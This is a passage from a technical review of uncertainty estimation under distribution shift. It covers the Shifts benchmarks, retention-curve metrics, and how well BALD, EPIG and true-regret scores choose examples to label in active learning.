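| Weather | 3.1 million records from tropical, dry and mild climates, September to early April | 561,105 records from the same climates and months | 576,626 records from snowy and polar climates, mid-May to early July |
| Translation | 62 million sentence pairs, mainly news and parliamentary text | 3,000 news sentences | 3,063 Reddit sentences |
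| Driving | 388,406 scenes from Moscow in dry weather | 26,865 scenes from Moscow in dry weather | 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain or snow |

### Uncertainty should follow error

Before Shifts, researchers usually tested robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data, and tested uncertainty estimates by checking whether they could tell the two kinds of data apart. Malinin and colleagues call these tests "two halves of a common whole". Because a model can be right about a shifted input and wrong about an unusual input from the familiar data, they want uncertainty to reflect how likely and how large an error is, whichever dataset the input came from.

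In the weather data, the source of a record is a poor predictor of error. An ensemble of ten models predicted the precipitation class correctly for 68.2% of the familiar records and 46.7% of the shifted ones, so both sets contained many right and many wrong predictions. A score could separate the two sets perfectly but rank the records at random within each. Its separation AUROC would be 1, but it would rank a wrong prediction above a right one in only about 61% of pairs.

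### Retention curves

An error-retention curve plots a model's average error over the whole test set against the share of its predictions retained. Researchers replace the rest with the true answers, starting with the most uncertain, so those inputs count as zero error, as if a perfect expert had handled them. The area under the curve is called R-AUC, and lower is better. AUGRC, a later metric, uses the same kind of averaging for selective classifiers.

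R-AUC has two weaknesses. If most errors are about the same size, it depends much more on the quality of the predictions than on their ranking. In regression, noise in the true answers dominates the curve once the system has rejected the large errors. Malinin and colleagues therefore added a second curve, which requires a threshold for an acceptable prediction. For temperature they chose an error of one degree, because most people cannot feel a smaller difference. The F1 score at each point combines the share of retained predictions that are acceptable with the share of acceptable predictions that the system retains:

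F1 = 2 × acceptable predictions retained / (predictions retained + all acceptable predictions)

Suppose a model makes five temperature forecasts. Ordered from most to least certain, they have errors of 0, 0, 2, 0 and 4 degrees. The three with no error are acceptable.

| Forecasts retained | Mean squared error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
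| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joining the squared errors with straight lines gives an R-AUC of 0.72. A perfect order, with the two bad forecasts last, would give 0.56, and a random order 2.0 on average. F1-AUC, the area under the second curve, is about 0.71 if we average the F1 scores for one to five forecasts. Higher is better, but a perfect order reaches only 0.78, because F1 is always low when the system retains few predictions. A random order averages 0.56. Published F1-AUC scores therefore fall in a narrow range, and a difference of two points can matter.

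### Better predictions or better ranking

Like AURC, R-AUC improves with either better predictions or better ranking. Malinin and colleagues intended this because users benefit from both, but it makes R-AUC hard to interpret as a test of uncertainty estimates alone.

The two effects can be roughly separated. A random order gives a straight line from the full error down to zero, so its area is half the average error. How far the actual R-AUC falls below that value reflects how good the ranking is. The table shows this comparison for the published temperature results. CatBoost builds many decision trees in sequence, and the transformers are neural networks adapted to tables of data.

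| Model | Root mean squared error (°C) | Area with a random order | R-AUC | Reduction from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, one model | 2.16 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 1% |
| CatBoost, ensemble of ten | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 33% |
| Transformer, one model | 2.05 | 2.10 | 1.39 | 34% |
| Transformer, Monte Carlo dropout | 2.01 | 2.02 | 1.32 | 35% |
| Transformer, ensemble | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.17 | 37% |

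The ensemble of CatBoost models had a much lower R-AUC than a single model. About a third of the improvement came from better forecasts and the rest from better ranking. The single model predicts a variance for each forecast, but ranking the forecasts by that variance was no better than chance.

The single transformer ranked its errors about as well as the CatBoost ensemble did, even though it predicts just one variance per forecast and has no measure of disagreement. Good ranking therefore doesn't require an epistemic estimate, which only the ensembles have. The transformer ensemble had the best R-AUC in the table, but more than half of its advantage over the CatBoost ensemble came from more accurate forecasts.

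### Total and epistemic scores on the weather task

Comparing several uncertainty scores from the same ensemble keeps the predictions fixed. Malinin and colleagues, who call epistemic uncertainty "knowledge uncertainty", compared three such scores for temperature prediction. Each ensemble member predicts a mean and a variance. The first score, total variance, is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. The other two scores are epistemic. One is the variance of the means alone. The other, expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL), measures how much the members' predicted distributions differ, averaged over pairs of members.

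For example, suppose two members predict 10 and 14 degrees, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the means is 4, the total variance is 5 and the divergence between the two predictions is 8. If each member instead predicts a variance of 16, the variance of the means is still 4 and the total variance rises to 20. The divergence falls to 0.5, because EPKL gives less weight to the same disagreement when the members predict more noise.

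The table shows the results on the evaluation set, as percentages.

| Score | CatBoost F1-AUC | CatBoost separation AUROC | Transformer F1-AUC | Transformer separation AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 52.4 | 66.0 | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Variance of the means (epistemic) | 49.8 | 78.3 | 51.8 | 68.8 |
| EPKL (epistemic) | 50.4 | 79.9 | 53.6 | 67.7 |

With CatBoost, EPKL was 14 points better than total variance at separating the datasets and 2 points worse at identifying acceptable forecasts. Those 2 points are between a fifth and a quarter of total variance's gain over a random order. This estimate is based on the published F1 at 95% retention, which implies that between 45% and 49% of the forecasts were within a degree of the truth. With that share, a random order would have an F1-AUC of about 44 and a perfect order about 71.

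Malinin and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested CatBoost, transformers and a combination of the two on temperature and precipitation, using both the development and evaluation sets. In all twelve comparisons, a total score had the highest F1-AUC and an epistemic score had the highest separation AUROC, so the score chosen by separation was never the best one for catching errors.

The size of the loss varied. With the transformer ensemble, EPKL was only 0.2 points behind total variance on temperature. On precipitation, though, using transformers widened the gap between mutual information and confidence (a total score) from 1.2 to 3.3 points.

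An experiment with extra training data helps explain why the total scores did better. The CatBoost ensemble had a root mean squared error of 1.52 degrees on familiar records and 2.37 on shifted ones. When the group added data from the missing climates and months to the training set, the error on shifted records fell only to 2.04. The extra data removed less than half of the gap in squared error. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because temperatures in those places and months are harder to forecast. That error is aleatoric, which epistemic scores are not meant to measure.

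Precipitation gives an even clearer example. A score that separated the two sets perfectly but ranked at random within each would have an R-AUC of about 0.187, compared with 0.214 for a random order (lower is better). The CatBoost ensemble's confidence had an R-AUC of 0.164, which makes it more useful to a user than that perfect separator, although its separation AUROC was only 66.2%.

None of these comparisons included a purely aleatoric score, so they do not show how much the epistemic part contributed to the success of the total scores.

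### Translation and driving

On the translation task, uncertainty was better at separating Reddit comments from news than at ranking errors. For an ensemble of three networks, a measure of total uncertainty separated the two sources with an AUROC of 80.1%. Its R-AUC was 34.6, only 5% lower than the 36.4 that a random order would have scored.

Part of the reason is the measure of error, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation. A sentence can have several good translations, so a good one gets a poor score if it uses different words from the reference. Errors also tend to be similar in size, which limits what even a perfect ranking could achieve. The result is therefore weak evidence against the uncertainty estimates, but it shows that a high separation AUROC does not guarantee a useful ranking.

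Driving showed the opposite pattern. Malinin and colleagues compared behavioral cloning, which learns to reproduce recorded trajectories step by step, with a deep imitative model, which can represent more complicated distributions over possible paths. The loss in the table is based on the probability of the vehicle's actual path under the predicted paths.

| Ensemble of five | Average loss | R-AUC | Reduction from ranking | Separation AUROC |
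|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 65.2 | 10.6 | 68% | 52.1% |
| Deep imitative model | 56.7 | 15.2 | 47% | 50.9% |

Neither ensemble separated Moscow from the new cities much better than chance. Across all the ensemble sizes in the main comparison, the separation AUROC on the evaluation set was between 50.9% and 52.8%. The retention curves, however, differed clearly between the two designs. Behavioral cloning had the higher loss but ranked its errors so much better that its R-AUC was lower. This ranking reduced R-AUC by 65% in the new cities, nearly as much as the 68% in Moscow.

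The low separation was still a problem. Behavioral cloning had an average loss of 57.8 in Moscow and 95.0 in the new cities, but its uncertainty was hardly higher in the new cities. A car that asked for help whenever its uncertainty exceeded a fixed threshold would probably have asked about as often in Tel Aviv as in Moscow, even though its predictions were worse in Tel Aviv. Malinin and colleagues suggest that driving is ambiguous everywhere, since nobody can know which way a car will turn if it does not signal. Yandex had also deliberately included more scenes in which its own system made mistakes, so the Moscow data may have been unusually difficult.

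A recent method can detect the change of city. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) adds a component to a trained network that predicts the second half of the observed five seconds from the first half. The method's score measures how strongly the component's internal signals would have to change to fit what happened. It separated the shifted scenes with an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for an earlier method.

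This improvement in separation need not mean better error detection. When De Vita and colleagues used the new component's prediction loss as the score, the AUROC was only 51.0%. The component was therefore hardly any worse at its own task on the shifted scenes, so the score that improved separation must have reflected some other difference. The AUROC does not show whether that difference also identifies bad forecasts of the next five seconds, the errors that matter to a passenger.

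### Shifts 2.0

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added a medical task and a shipping task. In the medical task, a model marks multiple sclerosis lesions on three-dimensional brain scans. The training set has only 33 scans, from four locations in France and the Netherlands, and the shifted test set has 74 from Lausanne, Switzerland. On a measure of overlap with experts' markings, the best ensemble scored 71.4% at the familiar locations and 59.5% in Lausanne.

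One result seemed to show that epistemic uncertainty is useful. On development scans from Ljubljana, a single network trained with dropout had an overlap score of 48.4%. Leaving dropout on and averaging five passes reduced the score to 44.7% but improved R-AUC from 8.8 to 6.8. Malinin and colleagues credited the epistemic estimate for this improvement and concluded that a less robust system can compete if its uncertainty estimates are informative.

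The result supports the general conclusion more strongly than it supports the explanation. The single network used entropy as its score, while the dropout passes used an epistemic score closely related to mutual information. Because both the predictions and the type of score changed, the improvement might also have appeared with the entropy of the averaged passes. Part of the task was also easy for every method, because most of a brain scan is plainly healthy tissue and the network is correctly certain about it.

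The shipping task is to predict a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, load and the weather. Sensors recorded the data every minute for four years. Models train on records with winds below 19 knots, and the shifted test set comes from a later period with stronger winds, when more marine growth had built up on the hull. The best ensemble had a root mean squared error of 1,243 kilowatts on records similar to the training data and 1,895 kilowatts on shifted ones.

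The group also built a simulated version from the physics of ships. It includes a test set of 2.5 million records in which every combination of conditions is equally likely, even those that captains avoid, such as high speed in a storm. On this set, an ensemble with some physics built in had an error of 1,204 kilowatts, compared with 1,427 for an ordinary neural ensemble. The neural ensemble still had a slightly lower R-AUC (4.2 against 4.4) because its ranking reduced the area by 59%, compared with 39% for the other ensemble. On the real data, the ensemble with built-in physics was the worst of the four on both measures.

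Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not test any action taken in response to uncertainty. The retention curve assumes that a perfect expert replaces each rejected prediction. Nobody had settled how to show a doctor the uncertainty of every point in a scan, or how a route-planning program should use an uncertain fuel estimate. Malinin and colleagues also warn that a model may do well on one fixed test set by luck, so a finding that holds on several tasks deserves more trust.

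### The challenge and later work

Yandex and its partners turned the three original tasks into a public competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, 50 participants from 13 countries entered the development phase, and 17 teams and individuals continued to the evaluation. The weather and driving tracks had winners, but the translation track did not because no entry beat the baseline.

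The 2021 and 2022 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the data. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) used the weather and shipping tasks to test robustness. Public access to the official shipping test set is restricted, so the paper reports results on the shifted development set. That set has milder winds and a shorter time gap, so these results cannot be compared with the 2022 scores.

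*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested on other data whether ranking itself gets worse under shift. It compared the accuracy of selective classifiers at each coverage with the best they could have achieved. The test data included artificially corrupted photographs and cancer scans from a hospital system absent from the training data. As the shift grew, accuracy fell further below the ideal, so the models lost some of their ability to identify easy inputs. The 2021 driving ensembles lost little of this ability, which suggests that the effect depends on the task and the kind of shift.

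Like the AUROC, retention curves depend only on the order of the uncertainty scores. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, also tested the size of the estimates. They had models predict intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Some of their seven datasets were old UCI problems, but they split the data by a physical variable instead of at random. For the concrete dataset, they trained models on samples up to 28 days old and tested them on older ones.

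The intervals from a deep ensemble contained the true value 96% of the time on familiar data, but only 60% of the time under the most severe shifts. Wider intervals still tended to go with larger errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets. An ensemble like this could have a good retention curve even though its intervals are much too narrow. Rescaling the intervals might fix this, but Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a correction learned on familiar data would work after the shift.

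The results give some support to epistemic estimates. Under severe shift, intervals from the four Bayesian and ensemble methods, which include an epistemic part, contained the true value between 54% and 70% of the time on average, compared with 40% to 55% for four methods that model only the spread of the data. The Gaussian process had the highest coverage, but its intervals were on average more than half as wide as the target's full range. The study found no systematic difference between methods on a score that penalizes both wide intervals and misses.

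The one dataset from a sensor in continuous use shows a kind of shift that an epistemic score may miss. The sensor measured carbon monoxide beside an Italian road. Models trained on readings from before December 2004 were then used to estimate carbon monoxide from the winter readings. In one run, the ensemble's intervals contained the true value in only 77% to 84% of hours in each month from December to March, and the Gaussian process's intervals did so in 69% to 74%. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the training range, but winter conditions and the sensor's aging had changed the relationship between the sensor's signals and the amount of gas in the air.

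## Choosing which examples to label

A model that has gone out of date, such as one trained on the gas sensor's early readings, needs new labels, and labels cost money. Active learning uses the model's scores to decide which examples people should label next. Researchers often treat success at this task as evidence that an epistemic score is good.

### The loop and the curve

Active learning begins with a small labeled set and a large pool of unlabeled examples. The model trains on the labeled set, and an acquisition function scores every example in the pool. People label the highest-scoring examples, the model trains again on the larger set, and the cycle repeats until the labeling budget runs out. In experiments, the labels usually exist already, and the researcher reveals them only for the chosen examples.

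After each round, the researcher measures accuracy on separate test data and plots it against the number of labels. The usual summary of the curve is the average accuracy over the T rounds:

accuracy area = (1/T) Σ (accuracy after round t)

Paplhám and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small standard image network. They started with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. When they chose images at random, accuracy rose from 59% at 2,000 labels to 86% at 10,000, and the area under the accuracy curve was about 0.78. A method that improves early gets a larger area than one that catches up only in the last round. The curve also shows how many labels are needed to reach a given accuracy. With random choice, it took about 6,000 labels to pass 80%. For regression, test error replaces accuracy, and lower is better.

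### BALD, EPIG and expected error reduction

The best-known epistemic acquisition function is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Neil Houlsby and colleagues introduced in 2011. It seeks the label that should teach the model most about its own parameters θ:

BALD(x) = H(θ) − average of H(θ | x, y)

The average is over the possible labels y, weighted by their probabilities under the model. BALD equals the mutual information. Paplhám and colleagues note that, for an exact Bayesian model, it is also the model's own expectation of its regret at x under the logarithmic loss.

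Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed a different target. Their expected predictive information gain (EPIG) measures how much the label of x should reduce uncertainty about predictions the model will have to make. Let x′ be a random input of the kind it will meet in use, and y′ the label of that input. Then

EPIG(x) = average of [H(y′ | x′) − H(y′ | x′, x, y)]

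where the average is over both x′ and y.

Expected error reduction (EER), which Nicholas Roy and Andrew McCallum proposed in 2001, seeks the largest fall in the loss itself. If R(D) is the expected loss on new inputs after training on the labeled set D, then

EER(x) = R(D) − average of R(D with (x, y) added)

Here y follows the true label probabilities. Adding a label doesn't change the irreducible part of the loss, so EER is the expected fall in regret across all inputs. It is by definition the best score for choosing one example to label, but nobody can compute it for a neural network because it requires the true probabilities and a new training run for every possible label of every candidate. With 49,000 images left in the CIFAR-10 pool and ten classes, choosing the next image would take 490,000 training runs.

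To estimate expected error reduction (EER), Roy and McCallum replaced the unknown label probabilities with the model's predictions and the test distribution with the pool of unlabeled examples. EER becomes expected predictive information gain (EPIG) if the loss is logarithmic, the model's probabilities replace the true ones, and the model updates by Bayes' rule.

To see how the scores differ, suppose a model predicts a 0.5 chance that the patient needs a cast for three kinds of wrist scan and reads all other scans perfectly. For children's wrists, it has two equally plausible rules, and a single label would show which is right. For a rare bone disease, it has a separate pair of equally plausible rules, and again one label would be enough. For ambiguous fractures, 0.5 is the correct probability, so more labels would not change the prediction.

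| Kind of scan | Share of future scans | Entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) | Expected fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's wrist | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 15 points |
| Rare bone disease | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 points |
| Ambiguous fracture | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy ranks all three equally. BALD rules out the ambiguous fracture but scores the other two equally, although labeling a child's wrist would prevent thirty times as many errors as labeling the other would.

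### From good choices to good estimates

Active learning can serve as a test because more data removes epistemic uncertainty, so labels should help most where that uncertainty is highest. A score that measures it accurately should therefore pick useful examples to label, and the retrained model should improve quickly. Hofman and colleagues say that, of the standard tests, active learning is arguably the one in which epistemic uncertainty plays the most direct role.

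More data did reduce the network's ignorance in the CIFAR-10 run with random choice, where mean regret fell from about 3.2 bits at 2,000 labels to 0.9 bits at 10,000. It is less clear that labelling the inputs where a model is most ignorant helps most. Regret describes the current model at one input, whereas the value of a label depends on how the retrained model does on all of them, so a score can correctly identify where the model is ignorant and still pick a label that helps little elsewhere. In a regression problem they built with a known curve, Paplhám and colleagues selected the top 20% of inputs by regret, by BALD and by EER. Any two of these selections shared at most 35% of their inputs.

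Labeling examples in batches weakens the link further. If the labels of 1,000 children's scans all depend on the same unknown rule, each scan has a BALD score of 1 bit, but labeling all 1,000 gives only 1 bit of information in total. A method that picks the scans with the highest individual scores could fill the whole batch with them. The standard CIFAR-10 protocol adds 1,000 labels at a time, so it tests how varied the top-scoring images are as well as how uncertain the model is about each one.

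### Information that does not help prediction

Bickford Smith and colleagues built an extreme case where BALD goes wrong even though the model's uncertainty is exactly right. The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Before any data arrive, the function has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, and its values at x and x′ have covariance exp(−(x − x′)²). Each observation is the function's value plus noise with variance 1. The aim is to predict the function between 0 and 1, but the labels come from the inputs M, 2M, 3M, …, M².

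One such label gives ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits of information about the function. When M is large, the inputs are so far apart that the function values there are almost independent, so the M labels together give about M/2 bits. Their joint BALD score therefore grows without limit as M increases. But the nearest input also moves further from the interval that matters, so the information the labels give about predictions there goes to zero. With M = 10, the labels give about 5 bits, but the closest one has a covariance of e⁻⁸¹, less than 10⁻³⁵, with the function at 1.

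A large pool contains some very odd examples. When Bickford Smith and colleagues enlarged a pool without changing the distribution it came from, the accuracy achieved with BALD fell steadily. Suppose one scan in 10,000 shows something bizarre. A pool of 1,000 will probably contain none of these scans, but a pool of a million will contain about 100. They may all have high BALD scores, in which case a method that picks the highest scores will send them to the doctors first. Karamcheti and colleagues had found something similar in 2021 with questions about images. On uncurated pools, BALD did no better than random choice until they removed a great deal of the data.

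Removing irrelevant examples beforehand is difficult because, as Bickford Smith and colleagues point out, an input that is rare in use can still share features with common ones, in which case its label is worth having. EPIG accounts for this automatically, but it needs a sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. The sample needs no labels, so a hospital could use scans that privacy rules prevent it from sending to annotators. If no such sample exists, the pool can serve as the sample.

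In their experiments, EPIG often led to more accurate models than BALD. Its advantage was largest when much of the pool was irrelevant, but persisted when the pool matched the inputs in use. This is good evidence for using EPIG to choose which examples to label. The results also count against judging an epistemic score by the accuracy curve it produces, because BALD's poor choices in the Gaussian-process example do not come from a poor estimate of what the model doesn't know.

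### Why BALD can still choose well

In practice, BALD often beats choosing examples at random, even though it can be a bad estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains this by distinguishing the long-run fall in a prediction's entropy from the information that the next label gives about the parameters. BALD can be used to estimate either.

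Suppose a model of a coin treats every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its prediction for the next toss is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the BALD score is 0.28 bits. If the coin lands heads 99% of the time, unlimited tosses would lower the entropy of the prediction to 0.08 bits, a fall of 0.92 bits. If the coin is fair, the entropy would not fall. The BALD score is far from the actual fall in both cases. But one toss, whether heads or tails, lowers the entropy of the model's beliefs about the coin by exactly the BALD score.

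In the paper's simulations, BALD was closer to the gain from one label than to the long-run fall. The paper doesn't claim that this holds everywhere.

The paper then looks at two earlier sets of active learning experiments in which BALD chose labels better than plain entropy did. Entropy was probably the more accurate estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty, because assuming that all of a prediction's entropy would eventually disappear was closer to the truth than BALD's estimate. This suggests that choosing labels well doesn't depend on estimating long-run reducible uncertainty. The paper's explanation is that in active learning, labels are chosen by looking only a step or so ahead, so a score that tracks the effect of the next label can do well even if it is wrong about the distant future.

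This explanation fits the evidence, but BALD may have won simply because it avoids ambiguous inputs, as in the table of wrist scans. Either way, a good accuracy curve does not show that BALD's number is close to the reducible uncertainty.

### The probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues compared many methods on active learning in their probly benchmark, using CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets. Each run began with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 more per round, for nine rounds on CIFAR-10 and ten on the tabular datasets. They ran each method with its own uncertainty score, with random selection, and with two simple scores that need only one set of probabilities per input. Least confidence picks the inputs whose highest class probability is lowest, and margin sampling picks those with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities.

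On the tabular data, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most did worse than an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples. Calibration methods, which adjust a single network's probabilities and don't estimate epistemic uncertainty, did best among them. Choosing examples by a method's total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by its epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful.

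Ensembles did better on CIFAR-10, clearly beating an ordinary network with margin sampling. But they matched that network even when they chose examples at random, which means much of their advantage came from better predictions. Two methods that use a single network came close to the ensembles. Total uncertainty again did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, although the gap was smaller than on one of the tabular datasets. Hofman and colleagues think this may be because few CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous.

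Paplhám and colleagues ran the same protocol on CIFAR-10 and reported the accuracy area for each type of score. An ordinary network had an area of 0.776 when the examples to label were chosen at random.

| Method | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
| Evidential network | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.807 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, half the units off | 0.777 | 0.793 | 0.787 |
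| Mean-field variational inference | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.606 |

The deep ensemble did best with its epistemic score, which is an exception to the general pattern. But the choice of score changes the area by at most 0.017 in any row, while the choice of method changes it by about 0.2. Mean-field variational inference is far below random choice with every score, probably because it is a weaker classifier. Trained on the full dataset, it was 89% accurate, compared with 96% for the ensemble. Across the 13 methods with all three scores, the aleatoric score had the largest area for seven and the epistemic score for three. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so the curve can barely be used to distinguish an epistemic estimate from an aleatoric one.

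To remove the effect of the predictor, Paplhám and colleagues also compared 31 runs that retrained the same ResNet-18 and differed only in how they chose which examples to label. Runs with a larger accuracy area produced models with lower mean regret under the logarithmic loss, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The area correlated only weakly, at 0.17, with how well an epistemic score ordered the retrained models' inputs by regret. A model can therefore improve quickly without becoming better at locating its remaining errors. The researchers measured the ordering with the same dropout score in every run, so the result does not show whether the scores used to choose good examples were themselves accurate.

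Someone who wants to learn about an uncertainty score from an accuracy curve therefore needs several controls:

- Run random choice with the same method, so that a better predictor doesn't get credit for choosing well.
- Compare the epistemic score with the aleatoric and total scores from the same models, and with margin sampling.
- Train one fixed network on the labels that each score selects. If the differences disappear, they came from the predictors.
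- Repeat the comparison with smaller batches, because a good score may pick 1,000 near-duplicates.
- Use several datasets, including noisy ones and at least one pool with irrelevant examples, and report the variation between runs.

Even with all of these, a poor result could mean either that the estimate is inaccurate or that accurate epistemic uncertainty is a poor guide to which examples to label. Hofman and colleagues leave this open, noting that an acquisition strategy can be only as good as the estimate it relies on. Two experiments from 2026 ruled out inaccurate estimates as the explanation by scoring examples with their true epistemic uncertainty.

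### Choosing by the true value

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, built an artificial world in which they could calculate the true label probabilities. They trained normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can both generate images and compute the exact probability density of any image. A flow trained on photographs of each class gives p(x | y), the density of image x in class y, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class:

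p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | k) p(k), summed over all classes k

The flows generate the images used as data, so these probabilities are exact. The main test used ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with images 64 pixels wide. Khorasani and colleagues compared choosing examples at random, by the entropy of the model's prediction, and by the true epistemic uncertainty, which they defined as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the model's. This divergence is the regret under the logarithmic loss.

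With the same number of labels, choosing by the true value raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy. In the middle of the run, it needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. On AFHQ, an easier set with only cats, dogs and wild animals, all three strategies finished with 97% to 98% accuracy.

Paplhám and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from real images with repeated human labels. They treated the annotators' votes as the true probabilities and chose which images to label by the current network's regret under the logarithmic loss. The images came from DCIC, a collection of datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species. Most runs started with 500 labels and added 500 more in each of eight rounds. In one version, labeling an image revealed only the majority label, and in the other it revealed the share of votes for every class. The table gives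 the accuracy areas, with the last column showing the best result from standard scores that use the same network, such as margin sampling or dropout's mutual information.

| Dataset | Random, majority label | True regret, majority label | Random, all votes | True regret, all votes | Best standard score, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthic | 0.653 | 0.605 | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.713 |
| MiceBone | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.827 |
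| Pig | 0.510 | 0.477 | 0.568 | 0.552 | 0.575 |
| Plankton | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Treeversity#1 | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.828 |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.762 | 0.732 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.799 |
| Turkey | 0.817 | 0.809 | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.873 |

When the labels were majority votes, choosing examples by true regret did worse than choosing at random in every run on six of the seven datasets. When the labels used all the votes, it stayed within 3% of random choice. Across both versions, a standard score beat true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

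The true regret did better on APPA-REAL, a collection of face photographs for which many people guessed the person's age. The models trained on all the guesses, starting with 100 photographs and adding 100 in each of ten rounds. Choosing photographs by true regret gave a lower average error than random choice for all 14 methods. With a deep ensemble, the average error was 6.32 years for random choice, 6.12 for the true regret and 6.09 for the ensemble's own epistemic estimate. For ten of the 14 methods, an estimated score gave a lower error than the true regret.

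### Why the oracle experiments disagree

Both experiments defined epistemic uncertainty as the regret under the logarithmic loss, so the definition cannot explain why the true value worked on ImageNet-64 and failed on DCIC. Both also scored the result by accuracy, which corresponds to a different loss. This mismatch does more harm when many images are ambiguous, and the number of ambiguous images may be the most important difference between the two experiments.

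Suppose annotators split 60/40 between two tree species for one photograph, and the network gives the majority species a probability of 0.99. The regret is 1.70 bits because the network is far too confident. But it already predicts the majority species, so adding the majority label would only confirm its prediction and perhaps make it more overconfident. For a second photograph, all the annotators agree, and the network gives the correct species a probability of only 0.4. The regret is lower, at 1.32 bits, so choosing by regret would select the first photograph, even though labelling the second would correct a mistake.

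Several results fit this account. On every DCIC dataset, ambiguity and regret went together more closely in networks trained on majority labels than in those trained on all the votes. Revealing the votes, which tell the network how ambiguous an image is, changed the median effect of choosing by regret from a loss of 3.9% to nothing. Choosing the most ambiguous images outright, by the annotators' true disagreement, was worse than random on all seven datasets with majority labels. (This also complicates the suggestion that aleatoric uncertainty is useful in active learning. A model's aleatoric estimate may help because it partly reflects the model's own ignorance.)

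ImageNet-64 has much less of this problem. Its average aleatoric uncertainty is about 0.14 bits per image, and the best possible classifier would be wrong 4% of the time. A large regret there nearly always means that the network has the class wrong, which a label can fix. Khorasani and colleagues attribute their result to entropy failing when aleatoric noise is substantial, but such low average uncertainty makes that explanation doubtful. Their true score may have done well because there was so little noise.

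Ambiguity doesn't fully explain these results. Even with all the votes, the true regret only matched random choice on most DCIC datasets, and standard scores did better. The true regret also did worse than random choice on both versions of an artificial dataset in DCIC, so computer-generated images are not enough to make it work. An image with a large regret may be unusual, so that the network learns little about the test images from its label. EER would skip such an image for the same reason that EPIG skips the rare disease.

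On APPA-REAL, the score and the test used the same loss, the absolute error in years. Age guesses are numbers, so a label for one face also shifts the predictions for similar ages. The experiment trained only a small network on top of fixed image features, so a badly chosen batch could not damage the features. Even under these favorable conditions, when each label gave only the median guess, one method's average error reached 26.9 years with the true regret, compared with 7.3 with random choice.

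The comparison also depends on how each experiment summarizes its curve. On DCIC with majority labels, the network trained on high-regret images started badly but caught up. It had the higher accuracy after the final round on five of the seven datasets, even though the area under its curve was smaller on six. Khorasani and colleagues saw a similar early dip on AFHQ when they chose examples by the true value. Their headline saving of 47.8% comes from the middle of the ImageNet-64 run, and an average over all rounds might be smaller.

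Khorasani and colleagues also gave their method an easier test, comparing it only with entropy and random choice, while Paplhám and colleagues tried up to nine standard scores per dataset. With 1,000 classes and few labels, a network's entropy may be high for almost every image, which would make it a poor guide to which images to label. Batch size could also matter, but Khorasani and colleagues do not report the batch size, labeling budget or network for this experiment.

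The artificial world would be a good place to settle the question, because its builders control how much the classes overlap. They could make the images more ambiguous in steps, add margin sampling and BALD for comparison, and report the area under the accuracy curve as well as accuracy midway through the run. If ambiguity is the main cause, the advantage of the true value should shrink with each step and return when labeling an example reveals its full label probabilities.

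## Measuring reducible error with repeated human labels

Paplhám and colleagues needed several people's labels for each image to choose images by true regret. The same labels allow a more direct test of an epistemic score, by checking whether it is high on the inputs where the model's regret is high. The idea comes from *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplhám, 2025), which describes a model that abstains only when its expected regret is too large. Paplhám and colleagues turned it into a benchmark in 2026. Hofman and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks had not systematically tested uncertainty methods on data that give a distribution over outcomes for each input.

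### Risk, Bayes risk and regret

Let p be the true label probabilities for an input and q the model's prediction. The expected loss of the model's prediction, or true risk T, is the sum of the loss of the best possible prediction (the Bayes risk, A) and the regret (E). Under the logarithmic loss the best possible prediction is p itself, so

T = −Σ pₖ log₂ qₖ

A = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

E = Σ pₖ log₂ (pₖ / qₖ)

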